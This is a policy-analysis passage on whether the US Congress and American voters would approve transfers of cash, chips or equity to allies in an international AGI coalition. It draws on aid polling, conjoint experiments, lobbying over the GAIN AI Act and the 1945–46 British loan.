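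Most aid goes to poor countries, while the partners in an AGI coalition would mostly be rich ones that contribute something in return, which could change who supports the transfer. Liberal members may back aid because it helps the poor, but that would not give them a reason to pay Japan or the Netherlands. Conservatives who object to redistribution might be more willing to pay for chipmaking equipment that the United States cannot easily get elsewhere. The effect of skilled districts might also disappear, because Milner and Tingley's explanation for it depends on what poor countries buy with extra income. A president would probably do best to describe the payment as a purchase, but members could then ask why a rich ally should receive more than its equipment is worth.

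## Public opinion: surveys and experiments on paying foreign countries

Members of Congress who vote on payments abroad have to guess how voters will judge them, though on foreign aid they have decades of polls to go by. Many Americans say the country spends too much on aid, but they also believe it spends at least twenty times more than it does.

### What people think aid costs

In February 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, KFF (2025) asked 1,322 adults what share of the federal budget went to foreign aid. The average guess was 26 percent, though the true share is about 1 percent. Goldberg and Woodworth (2026) show in *Budgetary Illusions* that typical guesses have stayed between 20 and 25 percent for more than three decades. College graduates guess lower, at 10 to 15 percent.

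KFF also asked whether the country had been spending too much on aid before Trump took office. At first, 58 percent said it had. After hearing the true share, only 34 percent did. The figure fell by 31 points among Republicans, 26 among independents and 14 among Democrats. Since KFF asked the same people twice, some may have changed their answer because they thought the interviewer expected it. But Goldberg and Woodworth, using a different method, estimate that about 36 percent of people who put aid at 1 percent of the budget without being told still think it is too much.

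Telling Republicans the true share of spending that goes to aid changes fewer minds than it used to. In June 2025, 79 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents thought the government spent too much on aid, according to AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs*. Goldberg and Woodworth find that 62 percent of the Republicans who held this view in 2025 kept it after learning the true share, compared with 34 percent of the Democrats. In 2000 the parties had hardly differed. Together, these figures suggest that about half of all Republicans would still think aid spending was too high after learning the true share. However, the sponsors of another survey, who were arguing for more aid, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *MAGA voters want foreign aid back. Here's what convinced them* that nearly two-thirds of Trump's core supporters thought the true level was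 about right or too low.

Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the same month that KFF found a majority saying "too much", the University of Maryland found that 89 percent of Americans, including 84 percent of Republicans, wanted to spend at least 1 percent of the budget on aid, as reported in The Fulcrum's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Oppose Deep Cuts to Foreign Aid*. In surveys up to 2010, people typically wanted to spend about 10 percent. The federal government now spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so 10 percent would be $700 billion, more than the $580 billion that Congress might have to appropriate for Forethought's project. A president should not take this answer literally, as it suggests that most people have no particular sum in mind when they say that aid is too high or too low.

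A president asking for money for AGI partners could not rely on the same correction, because the true figure might not be small. If Congress appropriated $580 billion in one year, that would be about 8 percent of federal spending. This share is many times what foreign aid actually receives, though less than a third of what people think it receives.

### Choosing between agreements

Polls on aid measure opinion about a total amount, but a negotiator needs to know which terms would make a deal more acceptable. Political scientists study this with conjoint experiments, in which people compare two possible agreements. A computer sets each feature at random, so cheap agreements are no more likely than expensive ones to have, say, strict monitoring. If people choose the cheap ones more often, the reason must be the cost.

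Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, used this method to survey 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person compared four pairs of climate agreements. The agreements differed in their cost to an average household, how countries divided the costs, how many countries took part, what share of emissions those countries produced, who monitored the countries, and the penalty for missing targets. The detailed figures below come from a 2012 draft, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*.

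In a forced choice between two agreements, respondents must pick one even if they would vote against both, so the results show which terms make an agreement more appealing but not whether it would pass. Bechtel and Scheve therefore also asked people how likely they were to vote for each agreement in a referendum.

In January 2012, at the height of the eurozone debt crisis, Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit showed each of 4,655 German voters eight rescue packages for Greece, Ireland, Italy or Spain (*Policy design and domestic support for international bailouts*, 2017). The voters rated each package separately, from "vote definitely against" to "vote definitely in favour". *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* describes an April 2021 experiment in which 1,751 Americans compared agreements to pay for vaccination around the world.

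The table shows the change in support in percentage points. For climate and vaccination, support means choosing one agreement over another. For the bailouts, it means not rejecting a package.

| Change in the terms | Experiment | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Household cost equal to 1 percent of GDP, up from 0.5 percent | Climate, four countries | −10 |
| $20 per household, up from $1 | Vaccination, United States | −18 |
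| German contribution of €418 billion, up from €123 billion | Bailouts, Germany | −16 |
| 80 countries take part, up from 20 | Climate, four countries | +9 |
| 160 countries take part, up from 20 | Climate, four countries | +15 |
| Germany pays 19 percent of the total, down from 53 percent, and the same amount in euros | Bailouts, Germany | +11 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of rich countries paying everything | Climate, four countries | +5 to +7 |
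| Recipient cuts its spending by 15 percent, up from 5 percent | Bailouts, Germany | +3 |
| High penalty for missing targets, instead of none | Climate, four countries | −5 |

### Cost, and who else pays

Higher costs reduced support in all three experiments, but by very different amounts per dollar. In the vaccination experiment, an extra $19 per household lowered support by 18 points. In the climate experiment, about $53 a month, or $640 a year, lowered American support by roughly 10 points. In the bailout experiment, an extra €295 billion, or around €7,400 per German household, lowered support by 16 points.

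Part of the reason may be that people valued a stable currency more than vaccines for other countries. They may also have judged each cost against the others on the screen, so that $20 looked expensive next to $1. Either way, these results don't establish a ratification limit in dollars. In Forethought's design, the $58 billion gap between the American share of the capital and the American share of the equity would be about $480 per American household, 24 times the highest price in the vaccination experiment. German voters considered much larger sums and did not reject all of them.

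The effect of other countries' contributions is more consistent. Germans cared about their country's share of a bailout even when its contribution in euros stayed the same. If support fell roughly in proportion to cost, cutting the German share from 53 to 19 percent raised public support as much as saving Germany about €200 billion would have.

Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi (2014), in *Obtaining public support for North-South climate funding*, found the same preference in an experiment on paying poorer countries to reduce emissions and adapt to climate change. They surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Germany, each of whom compared five pairs of proposals. In both countries, the share paid by other donors affected support far more than any other feature, according to their Good Authority article, *What type of climate-change funding for developing countries do Americans and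 Germans support?* (2014). Most of the increase in support came when the other donors' share rose from 10 percent to 30 or 50 percent. Raising it to 70 or 90 percent added only a little more.

Under the assumptions used earlier, the eight partner governments in Forethought's design would supply about 17 percent of the capital, near the unpopular end of this range. Other investors would supply 26 percent, but American voters might not give foreign governments credit for that. A president might gain more support by bringing in partners that could pay a larger share than by slightly reducing the American contribution.

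People may want others to contribute because they think this makes the agreement work better or because they think it is fair. Bechtel and Scheve found signs of both. Before the main experiment, they asked people how much of a gift card they would give to another winner, depending on how much that person gave them. People whose generosity depended most on the other person's were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in a climate agreement. The number of countries also mattered more than twice as much to people who strongly supported climate cooperation.

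The evidence on participation is not entirely consistent. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), Stanford's account of the published article, puts the gain from moving from 20 to 80 countries at about 15 points, compared with 9 in the draft. In a later experiment on about 6,000 people in China and the United States, news that other countries were failing to cut emissions did not undermine support for how agreements were designed. Voters may want costs divided fairly at the start but not turn against the deal when a partner falls behind.

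### Conditions and control

Some conditions on the recipient make a transfer more popular. Germans were more willing to accept a bailout if the recipient had to make larger cuts to its overall spending, but less willing if it had to lay off many public employees. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that ideology may explain the difference. An AGI partner's promise to secure its data centres or keep chips out of China would probably make a transfer more popular, as the spending cuts did, because it would not hurt foreign workers.

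Support for enforcement is more limited. People in the climate experiment preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. A low penalty for missing targets raised support in France and Germany but made no clear difference in Britain or the United States. A high penalty lowered support in all four countries. The penalty could fall on the respondent's own country, so voters may prefer rules that bind only their partners to rules that bind everyone.

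In Gampfer and colleagues' experiment, people in donor countries accepted making decisions about a climate fund jointly with the recipients, although the researchers had expected them to want donors to control the money. Only leaving the decisions to the recipients was clearly unpopular. This suggests that Americans might tolerate giving AGI partners some votes in a governing body, at least while the United States kept a majority or a veto. However, an AGI project's board might control a powerful technology rather than grants, and voters could be far less willing to share that control.

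Neither the recipients' income nor the damage they expected from climate change significantly affected support, although recipients with more efficient governments attracted more of it. The income result is mildly encouraging for a leader who wants to pay rich allies, because it suggests that voters don't require a recipient to be poor. But Gampfer and colleagues asked only about developing countries, so their experiment didn't test support for paying rich countries such as Japan or the Netherlands.

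Good terms can raise public support substantially, but not always to a majority. The design changes that Bechtel and Scheve tested turned majority opposition to a climate agreement into majority support in Germany, France and Britain. In the United States, they raised support from 29 to 47 percent.

### How firm the opposition is

At about the same time as the bailout experiment, Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit surveyed roughly 4,500 Germans on whether they favoured bailout payments in general (*Preferences for International Redistribution*, 2014). Sixty-one percent were against and 28 percent in favour. Two-thirds wanted Germany to pay less into the rescue fund, and fewer than 5 percent wanted it to pay more. A leader who saw only these answers might have concluded that no transfer could win public approval.

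Yet only 23 percent of the people in the experiment rejected all eight bailout packages, and only 8 percent said they would "definitely" vote against every one. About three-quarters accepted some packages and rejected others. Opposition was less flexible than this suggests, because Bechtel and colleagues counted neutral answers as acceptance. People who gave mixed answers would actively support about 37 percent of the packages. Even so, many who disliked bailouts in general were open to particular ones.

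Self-interest explained little about who opposed bailouts. Germans who worked for companies with strong trade ties to the rest of Europe were no more favourable than others, and neither were those in industries that depended on trade. People who owned stocks were somewhat more supportive. Altruism and a greater interest in national and international events than in local ones were better predictors. Bechtel and colleagues measured altruism by offering people the chance to give part of a €100 voucher they might receive to charity.

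These are only correlations, but they give reason to doubt that workers in the American chip industry would support transfers just because their employers would profit. Altruists might not help much either if the money went to other rich countries. In Germany, supporters of the far right and far left were more hostile to transfers than supporters of centrist parties, so a centrist coalition was possible. Such a coalition is harder to build in the United States, which has only two large parties.

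Some results on global redistribution are more favourable. Large recent surveys have found majorities in rich countries for a coordinated tax on billionaires and for climate policies that would send money to poorer countries, though politicians seldom propose either. To find out why such strong support has had so little effect on public debate, researchers have run experiments in the United States and four Western European countries on a global climate scheme that would cost all five countries money. One reason for caution is that respondents who approve of a scheme in principle have not yet heard a campaign against it.

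None of the experiments described here covered AI. They varied sums of money, the number of participants and the rules, but respondents never had to compare €10 billion in cash with the same value in chips, or a share of profits with a copy of the model weights. A conjoint experiment could test this by varying the form of the transfer, its cost, the partner, the security conditions and the votes that partners received. It would also need to vary what would happen without a deal, because whether Americans think the country could succeed alone may affect their answers more than any term of the agreement. Bechtel and colleagues left the no-deal outcome out of the bailout experiment because estimates of the cost of doing nothing were so uncertain, and the uncertainty about AGI is even greater.

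### Claims on AI's gains at home

Foreign partners would be asking for a share of something that many American voters already resent. In an NBC News exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, also report that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and most Republicans joined Democrats in opposing data centres nearby.

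Voters in ten states could also act on this view directly, through 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. The industry lost all but one of the contests, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Still, AI was not the main issue. In an earlier poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The exit-poll question also did not cover who should receive AI's profits or whether allies should have access to the technology.

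This hostility might make it easier to transfer computing capacity to partners. Forethought's design would place half of the project's capacity outside the United States. If three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data centre in their own community, many might be happy to let a partner have it. Complaints that an American district had lost an investment would carry less weight than they once did, although the district would also lose tax revenue, the benefit of data centres that voters are most willing to recognise.

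Money is different because people at home want it too. Senator Mark Warner's proposed National Workforce Transition Fund would use revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their workers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Warner may also become chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would give him influence over any transfer of model weights. A president might have to support his fund to win his endorsement of such a transfer, which would amount to paying a ratification premium to American workers.

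Electricity customers have a claim too. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, mainly about federal permits, that would also protect them from some of the costs of data centres. The vote suggests that domestic groups can win more than 60 votes in the Senate when their demands are part of a larger bill. A fund for foreign partners would find it harder to win that many.

Transfers to foreign partners would compete most directly with money for voters if the government promised every citizen a dividend from AI, as Alaska has done with its oil revenue since 1982. If an AGI project made a profit of $500 billion a year, the 10 percent of the equity that Forethought would reserve for other countries would earn $50 billion, or nearly $150 for each American. Most people would never think of that money as theirs without a dividend, but an opponent could tell voters who received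 one exactly how much larger their cheque would be if foreigners got nothing. A president could reply that there might be less profit to share without the partners, but voters would have to take that on trust.

Some voters may object to the project itself rather than to how its benefits are divided. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. A smaller payment to Japan won't win over voters who agree with them. A coalition like O'Keefe's, which would compensate partners for restraint, might appeal to these voters more than one that promised to build AGI sooner.

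### Whether voters would notice

One objection to all this evidence is that the surveys measure opinions about deals most people would never hear about. The closure of USAID gives this objection some support. In February 2025, around seven in ten of both Trump's and Harris's voters told KFF they had heard at least some news of the administration's plans for the agency. When KFF (2026) asked 1,343 adults fourteen months later whether the administration had cut foreign aid, 44 percent knew of major cuts, 14 percent thought the cuts were minor, and more than a third said they didn't know enough to answer. If so many people had lost track of the closure of a 60-year-old agency, the public could easily miss a chip licence or an adjustment to the coalition's voting rules.

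*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* notes that large majorities in favour of climate action can shrink quickly once people hear what it costs and who pays. In the bailout experiment, approval from the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund or another expert body added at most 3 points, far less than the effect of the cost or the German share. If opponents publicised an unpopular figure, a president could therefore struggle to win back support with endorsements. It might be better to publicise what the partners were paying.

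Opponents can block a transfer without persuading most of the country if they make enough legislators worry about the next election. This is easiest when the transfer is cash, but a scandal can draw attention even to chip licences, as it did to the approvals for China in 2026.

Even an attentive public may not stop a transfer. The eurozone bailouts were on front pages for months, and most Germans opposed them. Members of Angela Merkel's coalition threatened to vote against a larger fund, and the negotiations stalled repeatedly. Germany still committed to provide about 27 percent of the money. Its government could point to a crisis and argue that a collapse of the euro would hurt Germans too. An American president would have a similar argument only if voters believed that failing to bring in partners would leave the United States worse off.

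## Interest groups: who lobbies for and against transfers

Most voters would never hear about a licence to ship chips to a partner, but the company selling the chips would, as would American customers waiting for the same chips. The form of the transfer largely determines which of these groups gets involved.

Few domestic groups have a reason to lobby for cash transfers, since the main beneficiaries live abroad. Transfers of chips or cloud services have supporters among the American companies that sell them and opponents among American customers, who compete with foreign buyers for the same computing capacity. An AI developer would probably welcome partners as paying users of its models, but would probably fight a treaty that required it to hand over the weights. A leader who offers chips instead of cash can therefore gain powerful supporters at home, but also organised opponents that a cash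 payment might not have faced.

### Banks and the International Monetary Fund

A domestic industry can also lobby for cash transfers if some of the money comes back to it. Large American banks lend to foreign governments, and an IMF loan can help those governments repay the banks. Broz and Hawes (2006), in *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund*, examined whether members of Congress who received donations from these banks were more likely to vote for the American contribution to the IMF.

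The study analysed four votes in the House. Three were failed attempts in 1983, during the Latin American debt crisis, to take the money out of a larger bill. The fourth was the vote in April 1998 that delayed $18 billion during the Asian crisis. For each member, the study calculated the share of all campaign money in the previous election cycle that came from the political action committees of banks specialising in international lending. These committees, which collect donations and pass them on to candidates, had therefore made their contributions well before each crisis. The study also controlled for each member's party and ideology and for education in the district.

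When the banks' share rose by one standard deviation, the probability of a vote for the IMF rose by an average of about 12 percentage points for Democrats and 6 for Republicans. In 1998, the effect was about 7 points in both parties. As in Broz's later study, ideology mattered much more. The banks' share was small even for the members who relied on them most. At the time of the 1983 votes, the highest share was about 6 percent and the twentieth highest was 1.4 percent.

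The correlation does not show that the donations changed any votes, because banks may give to members who already agree with them. Of the twenty members who relied most on bank money, eighteen voted for the IMF, and most sat on the House banking committee. Their committee work could have attracted the donations and, separately, persuaded them that the Fund was useful. Broz and Hawes ruled out another explanation, that these members were representing districts where the big banks were major employers. They describe themselves as "largely agnostic" on whether the banks bought votes, but cite other work by Broz that found bank money did influence votes on a different American rescue fund. For a president trying to pass a transfer, donations from an industry that gains from it are therefore a reasonable guide to who will vote yes, but weaker evidence that more donations would change the result.

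The banks' interest in the IMF also made some members of Congress suspicious. In 1983, they would not approve money that looked like a bailout for banks unless Congress also tightened bank regulation. Congress put both in the same bill, which passed the House by only 217 votes to 211. If chipmakers and AI companies stood to profit from an AGI coalition, legislators might likewise demand new rules for those companies.

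AI companies have begun to donate in the same way as the banks. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and the AI developer Anthropic both set up political action committees in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. Researchers may eventually be able to repeat the IMF study using votes on chip exports.

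### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, chip sellers and chip buyers fought openly over the GAIN AI Act. It would have given American customers first claim on advanced AI chips that would otherwise go to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed it in September as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

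The priority rule worked through export licences. U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the version that six senators introduced as a separate bill in November, set these conditions for a licence to sell data-centre chips to a country of concern:

- The seller had to announce the chips publicly, give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them, and prefer any American who then took concrete steps to buy.
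- It could have no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips, and no reason to expect the sale to cause one within 12 months.
- It could not offer foreign customers better prices or terms than Americans.

The Commerce Department would have had to reject any application that did not certify all of this. The condition about backlogs could have stopped all sales to China. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had told investors that August, "Everything's sold out."

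Nvidia argued that there was no evidence of American buyers failing to get chips on time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* adds that Chinese customers could buy only less capable chips than Americans could. But the bill's supporters pointed out that the Chinese versions used the same scarce memory and packaging capacity. They also noted that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could fill every American order and then sell abroad as before. Nvidia would still have had to advertise each sale and wait, but it is hard to believe both that there was no shortage and that the rule would have done great damage.

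The bill's September statement of purpose mentioned small businesses, startups and universities, but they might not have gained much. Most advanced American chips go to a few large cloud companies, which rent out computing time to smaller users, according to the American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. The November text did not let officials favour one American buyer over another, so the largest companies could have bought most of the chips that the rule kept in the United States.

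The GAIN AI Act's main supporters included Microsoft, which backed it first, and Amazon, which joined in November. Anthropic also supported it, while Meta and Google did not comment, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Research institutes also criticized the bill. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that it could weaken the world market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* compared it to the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule.

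### How the bill failed

The House passed its defence bill in September 2025 without the GAIN AI Act. White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the act. The administration wanted American chips to spread around the world and feared the act would conflict with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept the provision anyway and passed its version of the defence bill in October by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. The vote was on the whole bill, not just the chip provision.

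The decision came when the two chambers had to agree on a final text. In late November, White House officials asked members of Congress to reject the provision. On December 3, Huang met Trump and then visited members of Congress, and by that evening negotiators were reported to have left the provision out. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the result a massive win for the company.

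Nvidia won without spending the most on lobbying. The table uses the 2025 lobbying totals in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cover every issue each company lobbied on.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Public position on the GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | None |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | For |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | None |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | For |
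| Nvidia | $4.9 million | Against |

Amazon and Microsoft together spent more than five times as much on lobbying as Nvidia but lost. They may have spent little of that on this bill, but the totals are no evidence that greater spending decided the outcome. The White House sided with Nvidia, but the record doesn't show whether Nvidia's lobbying persuaded the administration or the administration already wanted more chips sold abroad.

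Senator Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million campaigning against his bill, as Eastland of Bloomberg reported in December 2026. That seems too high if he meant disclosed lobbying, because Nvidia reported about that much for all its lobbying in 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a higher total of $6 million for that year, but $5 million would still be nearly all of it. Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025, as summarised by Quiver Quantitative, covers $1.46 million and lists the defence bill alongside energy, quantum computing and workforce development.

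Nvidia's win may not last. By December 2026, the company had lost much of its support in Washington, and congressional leaders had cleared three measures aimed at China for inclusion in the next defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. At a Senate hearing that month, Huang himself said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

### If the buyers were allies

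The priority rule was aimed at rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation assured senators that the bill placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. This was not quite true of the amendment Banks and Warren had submitted (Congressional Record, 2025), which required a licence for exports to every country outside certain listed groups. It also counted a country as "of concern" if American intelligence believed the country intended to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed state. Either rule could have covered a less established partner, but the November version dropped both.

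During a shortage, American buyers could easily ask for priority over allies as well, since a chip sent to Japan is as unavailable to an American startup as one sent to China. The security argument for such a rule would be much weaker, so fewer senators would probably support it, but the cloud companies' commercial interest would be similar.

As a possible compromise, the November bill would also have let "trusted" American companies send chips without the usual licences to countries that were not of concern, provided the companies still owned and controlled the chips once they were running. A trusted company had to meet security standards and could not place most of its computing power outside the United States. Microsoft or Amazon could have used this exemption to build data centres in allied countries more easily.

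An AGI coalition could adopt the same arrangement. Chipmakers would sell their chips, cloud companies would run the data centres, and security officials would worry less about theft. American ownership would probably raise the ratification limit, but it would lower *λ*, the value of each unit to the partner, because the American owner could still cut the partner off. The arrangement therefore helps only if the limit rises enough to offset the lower *λ*.

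A chipmaker that supports exports may still oppose a coalition. Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act to protect sales to China, and most proposals for an AGI coalition would keep advanced chips away from China. Nvidia might therefore oppose a treaty that eased sales to Japan but tightened the ban on sales to China. Even among the partners, a seller would rather supply the highest bidder than the country whose cooperation the United States most needs.

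### Transfers designed for exporters

A government can give exporters a stake in a cash transfer by requiring the partner to spend the money on their products. Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat from New Hampshire, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, proposed a fund of this kind on May 19, 2026. Their U.S. Tech PATH Act would set up an office in the State Department to subsidise allied governments' purchases of American technology. The subsidies would cover AI models, chips, cloud computing, telecoms equipment, cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026). The bill's stated aim is to stop governments from choosing cheaper Chinese products.

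MeriTalk's *Sens. Shaheen, Ricketts Push Tech Export Bill for Allies* reports that the bill would authorise $500 million through 2031 and borrow some of its methods from the programmes through which allies buy American weapons. It would also help small American companies export, which gives it potential supporters in many more districts than the few where companies design advanced chips.

Suppose that in the earlier two-country example, B needs 5 but A's legislature would approve only 4 in cash. Suppose also that exporters' support would raise the limit to 8 if B had to spend the money on A's products. If B valued those products at three-quarters of their cost, the transfer would be worth 6 to B, and the deal would be possible. The Marshall Plan also had purchasing rules. The partner loses little from such a restriction if it was going to buy American chips anyway, which is likely for countries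 with no good alternative to Nvidia.

The proposed fund is tiny by the standards of an AGI project, at 0.05% of the $1 trillion in Forethought's design. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since May, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Shaheen, who did not run for re-election, will leave the Senate then.

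The Trump administration launched the American AI Exports Program in 2025 to promote packages of chips, models and related technology that American companies assemble for foreign buyers. The programme helps exporters without creating a new fund. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the programme was the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to IANS's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. By May, the Commerce Department was running a process to select which packages to promote. In August, the State Department launched a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

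A partner that pays full price for a package receives a transfer only insofar as access itself is valuable, for example because it gets scarce chips sooner. Charging full price makes the programme easy to defend at home, but it would do little for a partner that wanted a share of the profits or compensation for giving up its own AI project.

### AI developers, unions and opponents of data centres

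AI developers have become major lobbyists. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, but Infobae notes that Nvidia used a different accounting method, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

These reports name the subjects a company raised but often not what it asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a topic does not show whether a company supports or opposes a measure, and that spending does not measure success. Meta, for example, took no public position on the GAIN AI Act but listed AI chip exports among its lobbying subjects at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

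According to its 2026 report, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which could matter for transfers of know-how. A joint AGI project might need American companies to pool research with each other as well as with foreign partners, and they could be reluctant to do so without such protection. But the report does not mention foreign partners in relation to this lobbying, and a company could want protection for sharing safety warnings without wanting to share its best methods.

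The clearest precedent for union lobbying is the 1998 dispute over IMF funding. Broz and Hawes report that the executive council of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, urged Congress to reject US participation in the IMF unless borrowers adopted strict labour standards. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the funding and counted a Senate vote on it in its ratings of legislators. Unions might similarly ask that partners meet labour standards in data centres and chip factories built with American money. They might also object that construction jobs were going abroad.

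Opponents of data centres have focused on local projects and electricity bills. Anthropic lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to make data-centre developers pay their electricity costs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). If local opposition stopped enough projects, cloud companies would have chips but too few places to install them, and might lobby to build in partner countries instead. Under the GAIN AI Act's November text, a company that moved most of its computing power abroad would have lost its exemption from the licence rules, so even cloud companies that supported the Act might then have wanted to change it.

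## Past cases: money for allies and international bodies

Presidents have often asked Congress to approve transfers to other countries, and exporters' support was only one influence on whether Congress agreed. The five cases below, all since 1945, cover most of what partners in an AGI coalition might want: cash, technology, a share of revenue, votes, and contributions to a joint project.

### The British loan of 1945–46

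Britain was close to bankruptcy at the end of the Second World War. It had depended on Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying allies, which the Truman administration ended abruptly in August 1945. That month the economist John Maynard Keynes, who would lead the British negotiators, told ministers that the country needed about $5 billion in American aid. In *Our Overseas Financial Prospects*, Keynes (1945) expected the Americans to insist on calling the money a credit. He would accept the word if it was "no more than a camouflage" for a grant, but he warned that Congress might reject any plan good enough for Britain.

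American officials thought Congress would want something in return for aid to Britain. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State* (1945), William Clayton of the State Department reported from London that the two countries needed a broad understanding on trade before the administration could ask for large-scale aid. Britain and its empire gave each other lower tariffs and restricted the exchange of pounds for dollars, and both practices hurt American exporters. The *New York Herald Tribune*, in an article archived by Papers Past, called a grant of $3 billion to $6 billion politically "preposterous" and suggested something between a gift and a commercial loan.

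An internal Federal Reserve account describes the bargaining that followed. The British hoped for $5 billion to $6 billion as a grant or an interest-free loan. In October, the Americans settled on 2 percent interest, enough to cover what the money cost the United States, with no interest for the first five years. The British then proposed $5 billion, of which $2 billion would be a gift. They would have paid about $95 million a year for fifty years on the rest, a total of $4.75 billion. The Americans refused because this was almost the same as lending $5 billion without interest.

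The limit came partly from the administration. Near the end of the talks, the State and Commerce Departments were willing to lend $3.85 billion, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve insisted on $3.5 billion. Truman approved a compromise of $3.75 billion. Federal Reserve officials were bargaining for terms they wanted themselves, as well as terms Congress would pass.

The United States and Britain signed the loan agreement on December 6, 1945. Britain would repay the loan over fifty years and owe no interest in years when its foreign earnings were too low. In return, it promised that within a year of the agreement taking effect, other countries could convert the pounds they earned from current trade into dollars.

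These terms included only a small gift. Waiving five years of interest at 2 percent saved Britain at most about $350 million in present value, while the rejected British proposal would have been worth almost $2.3 billion on the same basis. However, the loan was worth more to Britain than it cost the United States, because nobody else would have lent Britain so much at such a low rate. In the terms of the earlier two-country example, *λ* was above 1.

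Keynes defended the deal in the House of Lords, as recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 18 December 1945 vol 138 cc777-897* (1945). He said that appeals to Britain's wartime sacrifices had achieved little in Washington, and that he had won the most sympathy by describing how strong a competitor Britain could become again. He suggested that the Americans had made the terms "look a little less liberal than they really are" to meet criticism at home. He also thought peers had paid too little attention to the Lend-Lease settlement, which cancelled Britain's obligations for more than $20 billion of supplies it had used during the war. The Lend-Lease Act already let the president decide what repayment was satisfactory, so this transfer, the largest in the package, did not need a new vote in Congress.

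The loan did need one, and a Gallup poll found Americans opposed it by two to one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A debt the British paid*. But it had strong organised support. Time's *Would Congress approve the $3,750,000,000 loan to Britain?* reported that the heads of a major union federation and the US Chamber of Commerce both told senators it would help American workers. Only three witnesses opposed the loan at the hearings. Knapp (1946) reported in *Support for British loan by Senators Vandenberg and Buck* that Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, called the loan "a gigantic speculation" but thought rejecting it might be a greater one.

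The Senate nearly wrecked the agreement. On May 7, 1946, a motion to end debate, which needed two-thirds, got a tie of 41 to 41, according to Voteview's *79th Congress > Senate > Vote 137* (1946). The next day, senators voted on an amendment that would have made Britain give up its title to Atlantic military bases in return for the money. The majority leader warned that this would kill the loan. The amendment failed by 45 votes to 40, according to Chronicle (Levin)'s *Clearing Way for Loan to Britain* (1946), so three senators switching sides would have reversed the result. The Senate passed the loan by 46 to 34 on May 10. The House followed on July 13 by 219 to 155, which Time's *National Affairs* described as "surprising room to spare".

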